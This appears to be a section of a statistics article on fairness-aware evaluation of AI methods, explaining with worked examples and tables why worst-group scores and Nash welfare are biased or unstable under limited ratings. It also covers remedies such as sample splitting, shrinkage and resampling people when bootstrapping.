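A comparison of methods can pick the wrong winner by chance because each group's score rests on a limited number of ratings. In an average, overestimates for some groups tend to offset underestimates for others. The worst-group score is the lowest of the group scores, so it often comes from the group whose score was most underestimated by chance. Nash welfare magnifies small errors in scores close to zero.

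### Why the measured minimum is too low

Suppose ten groups each give 50 yes-or-no ratings, and a group's score is its share of yeses. An *even* method truly scores 0.60 with every group. An *uneven* method scores 0.55 with one group and 0.90 with the other nine. Many people would prefer the uneven method, but the even one has the higher minimum. The measured minimum usually reverses that order:

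1. A group with a true score of 0.60 has a standard error of √(0.60 × 0.40 / 50) = 0.069.
2. The lowest of ten independent draws from a normal distribution is, on average, 1.54 standard deviations below the mean.
3. The even method's expected measured minimum is therefore 0.60 − 1.54 × 0.069 = 0.49.
4. The uneven method's worst group is so far below the rest that it almost always has the lowest measured score too, so the expected measured minimum is about 0.55.

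If different people rate the two methods, the uneven method gets the higher measured minimum about 72% of the time and the even method about 20%, with ties in the remaining cases. The averages are much more reliable, since their standard errors are about 0.02 and the true gap between them is 0.265.

This bias is largest when all groups have the same true score, so it penalises methods that serve every group equally well. The even method would need about 230 ratings per group for its expected measured minimum to reach 0.55, and about 5,700 for it to come within 0.01 of the true minimum.

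Splitting the same people into more groups makes the problem worse, as the table shows for the even method with 500 ratings.

| Groups | Ratings per group | Expected average | Expected measured minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 250 | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| 5 | 100 | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| 10 | 50 | 0.60 | 0.49 |
| 20 | 25 | 0.60 | 0.42 |

Groups this small are common. In the diabetes data that *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024) uses as an example, almost half of the groups have fewer than 25 samples.

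Measures of the gap between groups have a similar bias. In *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022) split 5,000 simulated people into 5 to 150 equal groups and tested six such measures, including the difference between the highest and lowest group scores. All six overstated the true differences, and the error grew with the number of groups. A model could therefore look less fair across 40 languages than across 15 age bands even when the true differences are the same.

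### Correcting the minimum

No correction removes the bias in every case. *Estimating the Maximum Expected Value* (Van Hasselt, 2013) studies the winner's curse described earlier, which is the same problem with a maximum in place of a minimum. It cites proofs that no estimator of the maximum expected value is unbiased for all sets of normal distributions, or for several other common families.

One remedy is to find the worst group on half of the data and score it on the other half. A group that scored low by chance on the first half is no more likely than any other to do so on the second. For the even method, the expected result is exactly 0.60, whichever group is selected. For the uneven method it is still about 0.55, so on average the even method now correctly ranks higher.

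Splitting the ratings in half makes each score noisier, because it rests on only 25 ratings. *Addressing Maximization Bias in Reinforcement Learning with Two-Sample Testing* (2022) describes swapping the halves and averaging the two results, which recovers some of the lost precision. With this averaging, the even method would still score higher only about two-thirds of the time.

Splitting the data also introduces a bias, in the opposite direction. If the first half picks a group that isn't the worst, the result is too high. Suppose ten groups have true scores of 0.55, 0.56 and so on up to 0.64. The true minimum is 0.55, but the split estimate would average about 0.58 and the ordinary minimum about 0.48. Splitting is better here, but van Hasselt shows that it can sometimes have the larger error. In an example he cites, a classifier had a true error rate of 50%. Reporting the lowest error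 across its settings gave 41.7%, while separating the choice of setting from the scoring gave 54.2%.

A second remedy is to average the lowest scores, as *Who Should We Listen to More?* does with the lowest tenth of personas. With 100 groups that each have 50 ratings and a true score of 0.60, the expected minimum is about 0.43 and the expected average of the lowest ten is 0.48. Averaging reduces the bias but doesn't remove it, since the lowest ten groups are still there partly because sampling error lowered their scores. With only ten groups, the lowest tenth is a single group, so the average equals the minimum.

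Averaging also changes the criterion. Over the three lowest of ten groups, the uneven method's true score is 0.78 and the even method's is 0.60, because two well-served groups offset the badly served one. This measure therefore does not suit an evaluator who wants to protect every group.

The third remedy, *shrinkage*, pulls each group's score towards the overall mean, and pulls noisier scores further:

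shrunken score = overall mean + k × (group score − overall mean), where k = V / (V + SE²)

SE is the group's standard error and V is the variance of the groups' true scores. An evaluator can estimate V by subtracting the average squared standard error from the variance of the measured scores. Lum and colleagues use this correction, which dates from the 1950s. If the estimate is negative, the evaluator sets it to zero.

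For the even method, most of the variation between groups is noise, so V is usually small and shrinkage raises the lowest score from 0.49 to about 0.58. But shrinkage also raises the uneven method's lowest score, from 0.55 to about 0.64, because a score that far below the other nine groups' is probably partly due to sampling error. The even method therefore still has the lower worst-group score. Shrinkage makes the typical group's score more accurate, but it can hide an exceptionally low-scoring group, which the minimum is supposed to detect.

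| Expected estimate | Even method | Uneven method |
|---|---|---|
| True minimum | **0.60** | 0.55 |
| Lowest measured score | 0.49 | **0.55** |
| Worst group chosen on one half, scored on the other | **0.60** | 0.55 |
| Average of the three lowest measured scores | 0.53 | **0.75** |
| Lowest score after shrinkage | 0.58 | **0.64** |

Shrinkage is most useful when there is too little data for separate estimates. In *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026), 23,404 people in the United States and the United Kingdom compared 28 language models. Each of the 22 demographic groups supplied between 1,848 and 2,636 comparisons, but 28 models form 378 pairs, so each group averaged only five to seven comparisons per pair. The researchers therefore fitted one statistical model to all the data, with an overall score for each language model and adjustments for age, ethnicity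 and politics.

Groups can also differ in size. In a version of this dataset restricted to 15 models, *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) reports 14,266 votes from the largest ethnic group and 1,392 from the smallest. The smallest group's score would have a standard error about three times as large as the largest group's, so the smallest group is more likely to look worst by chance.

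### Nash welfare near zero

When all scores are well above zero, Nash welfare is about as stable as the average. For the even method, both have a standard error of about 0.02. Nash welfare becomes less stable when a group's score is close to zero.

A method that scores 0.90 with each of nine groups and 0.02 with a tenth has a true Nash welfare of 0.615. The table shows how the result varies with the number of yeses among the tenth group's 50 ratings, assuming the other nine scores are measured exactly. The last column shows the result of adding 0.1 to every score before multiplying and subtracting it at the end.

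| Yeses from the tenth group | Probability | Average | Minimum | Nash welfare | Nash welfare, offset 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36% | 0.810 | 0 | 0 | 0.694 |
| 1 | 37% | 0.812 | 0.02 | 0.615 | 0.709 |
| 2 | 19% | 0.814 | 0.04 | 0.659 | 0.722 |
| 3 | 6% | 0.816 | 0.06 | 0.686 | 0.733 |

A single yes answer raises Nash welfare from 0 to 0.615 but barely changes the average and the minimum. More than a third of the time, the method would score zero on Nash welfare and rank below a method that gave every group 0.05.

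*An Axiomatic Theory of Provably-Fair Welfare-Centric Machine Learning* proves that the amount of data needed to estimate Nash welfare has no upper limit when groups have different weights. Suppose one group always says yes and another, with weight w, says yes with probability q. Nash welfare is then q^w. An evaluator who sees no yeses in a sample from the second group can't tell whether q is 0 or just tiny. But with w = 0.1, Nash welfare is 0 if q is 0 and 0.2 if q is one in ten million. In the second case, the evaluator would need about 29 million ratings from that group to estimate Nash welfare to within 0.1 with 95% confidence. The average and the minimum don't have this problem, because neither can be off by more than the largest error in any group's score.

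In the table, an offset of 0.1 narrows the range of results from 0–0.686 to 0.694–0.733, but it also moves the zero point, which can change the winner. A rival that gave every group 0.70 would truly beat this method on ordinary Nash welfare, by 0.70 to 0.615, but would lose with the offset, by 0.70 to 0.709. An evaluator should therefore fix the offset before seeing the scores, publish it, and check whether halving or doubling it changes the winner.

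### Resampling people as well as prompts

The standard errors above assume that the 50 ratings in a group are independent, which they aren't if the same person gives several of them. Suppose ten people give five ratings each, and two ratings from the same person have a correlation of 0.5. The variance of the group's score is then 1 + (5 − 1) × 0.5 = 3 times as large, and the standard error rises from 0.069 to 0.12. The even method's expected minimum falls to about 0.42.

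Evaluators often estimate uncertainty by *bootstrapping*, which means drawing many new samples from the collected data, with replacement, and recalculating the result each time. If they resample only prompts, they treat the raters as fixed and miss the variation between people. A better procedure is as follows:

1. Within each group, draw people with replacement and keep all of each person's answers together.
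2. Draw prompts with replacement too, since a different set of prompts could also change the result.
3. Use the same draw for every method if the same people rated them all, so that an unusually harsh rater affects every method.
4. Recalculate each criterion and record which method wins.

Judges and wording also add variation. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) cites a finding that ordinary standard errors were 40% to 60% too small because they ignored both, so the corrected errors were about 1.7 to 2.5 times as large.

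Bootstrapping increases the downward bias in the minimum because each resample adds noise to scores that are already noisy. The even method's true minimum is 0.60 and its measured minimum is 0.49, but its average minimum across resamples is only about 0.45. The uneven method would win in about 80% of resamples, which an evaluator could mistake for strong evidence in its favor.

Lum and colleagues found the same problem when they measured the variance between groups. They simulated 100 groups of 50 with identical true performance, and the ordinary 95% bootstrap interval never contained the true variance of zero in 1,000 repeats. After they subtracted both the original noise and the noise from resampling, the interval contained it 99.7% of the time. That correction applies only to the variance. For the minimum, an evaluator can split the people into halves before resampling within each half.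 Resampling first could put copies of the same person in both halves, and the bias would return.

### How often each method wins

A ranking doesn't show how close the scores were, so an evaluator should also report how often each method comes first across resamples. Petrova and colleagues report a similar figure, but they calculate it from a statistical model instead of by resampling. They estimate a 95.6% probability that Gemini 2.5 Pro is the best of the 28 models, but they can't reliably separate many of the lower-ranked ones.

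In *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?*, the full ranking of eight models was not stable across 10,000 resamples. Each of the four models in the middle kept its rank in only 27% to 48% of resamples. Resampling can't detect every source of instability. Switching between two reasonable rules for combining data from different rounds of collection changed the results for four of the eight models.

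The same caution applies to scores for individual groups. *Beyond the Mean* (2026) tested a language model that simulates survey respondents. On a measure of agreement where 1 is perfect, the model scored 0.85 overall but only 0.40 for conservatives. The researchers call such gaps "suggestive" because the small groups had wide confidence intervals.

Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, apply several of these safeguards to a method that gives different groups different mixtures of responses. One test used 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees to score six overlapping groups. Each group's score was its satisfaction with its best fixed mixture of coffees divided by its satisfaction under the method, so a score of 1 means the method matched that mixture and a higher score is worse. They chose the groups using a separate tenth of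 the data, although they had already seen the dataset. They then repeatedly trained on nine-tenths of the remaining people and tested on the rest.

The worst group's score averaged 1.08 for the new method and 1.28 for Nash learning from human feedback. Brodkey and colleagues compared the two methods on the same splits and widened the confidence interval because the training sets overlap. The difference was 0.20, with an interval from 0.15 to 0.25, so it is unlikely to be due to chance for these six groups.

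Each worst-group score is the lowest group score within a run, averaged over runs, which makes every method look somewhat worse than it is. Averaging each group's score over runs first would reduce that bias, but it would no longer measure how the worst-off group fares under a single trained model. That matters because users get only one model, and different runs might fail different groups badly.
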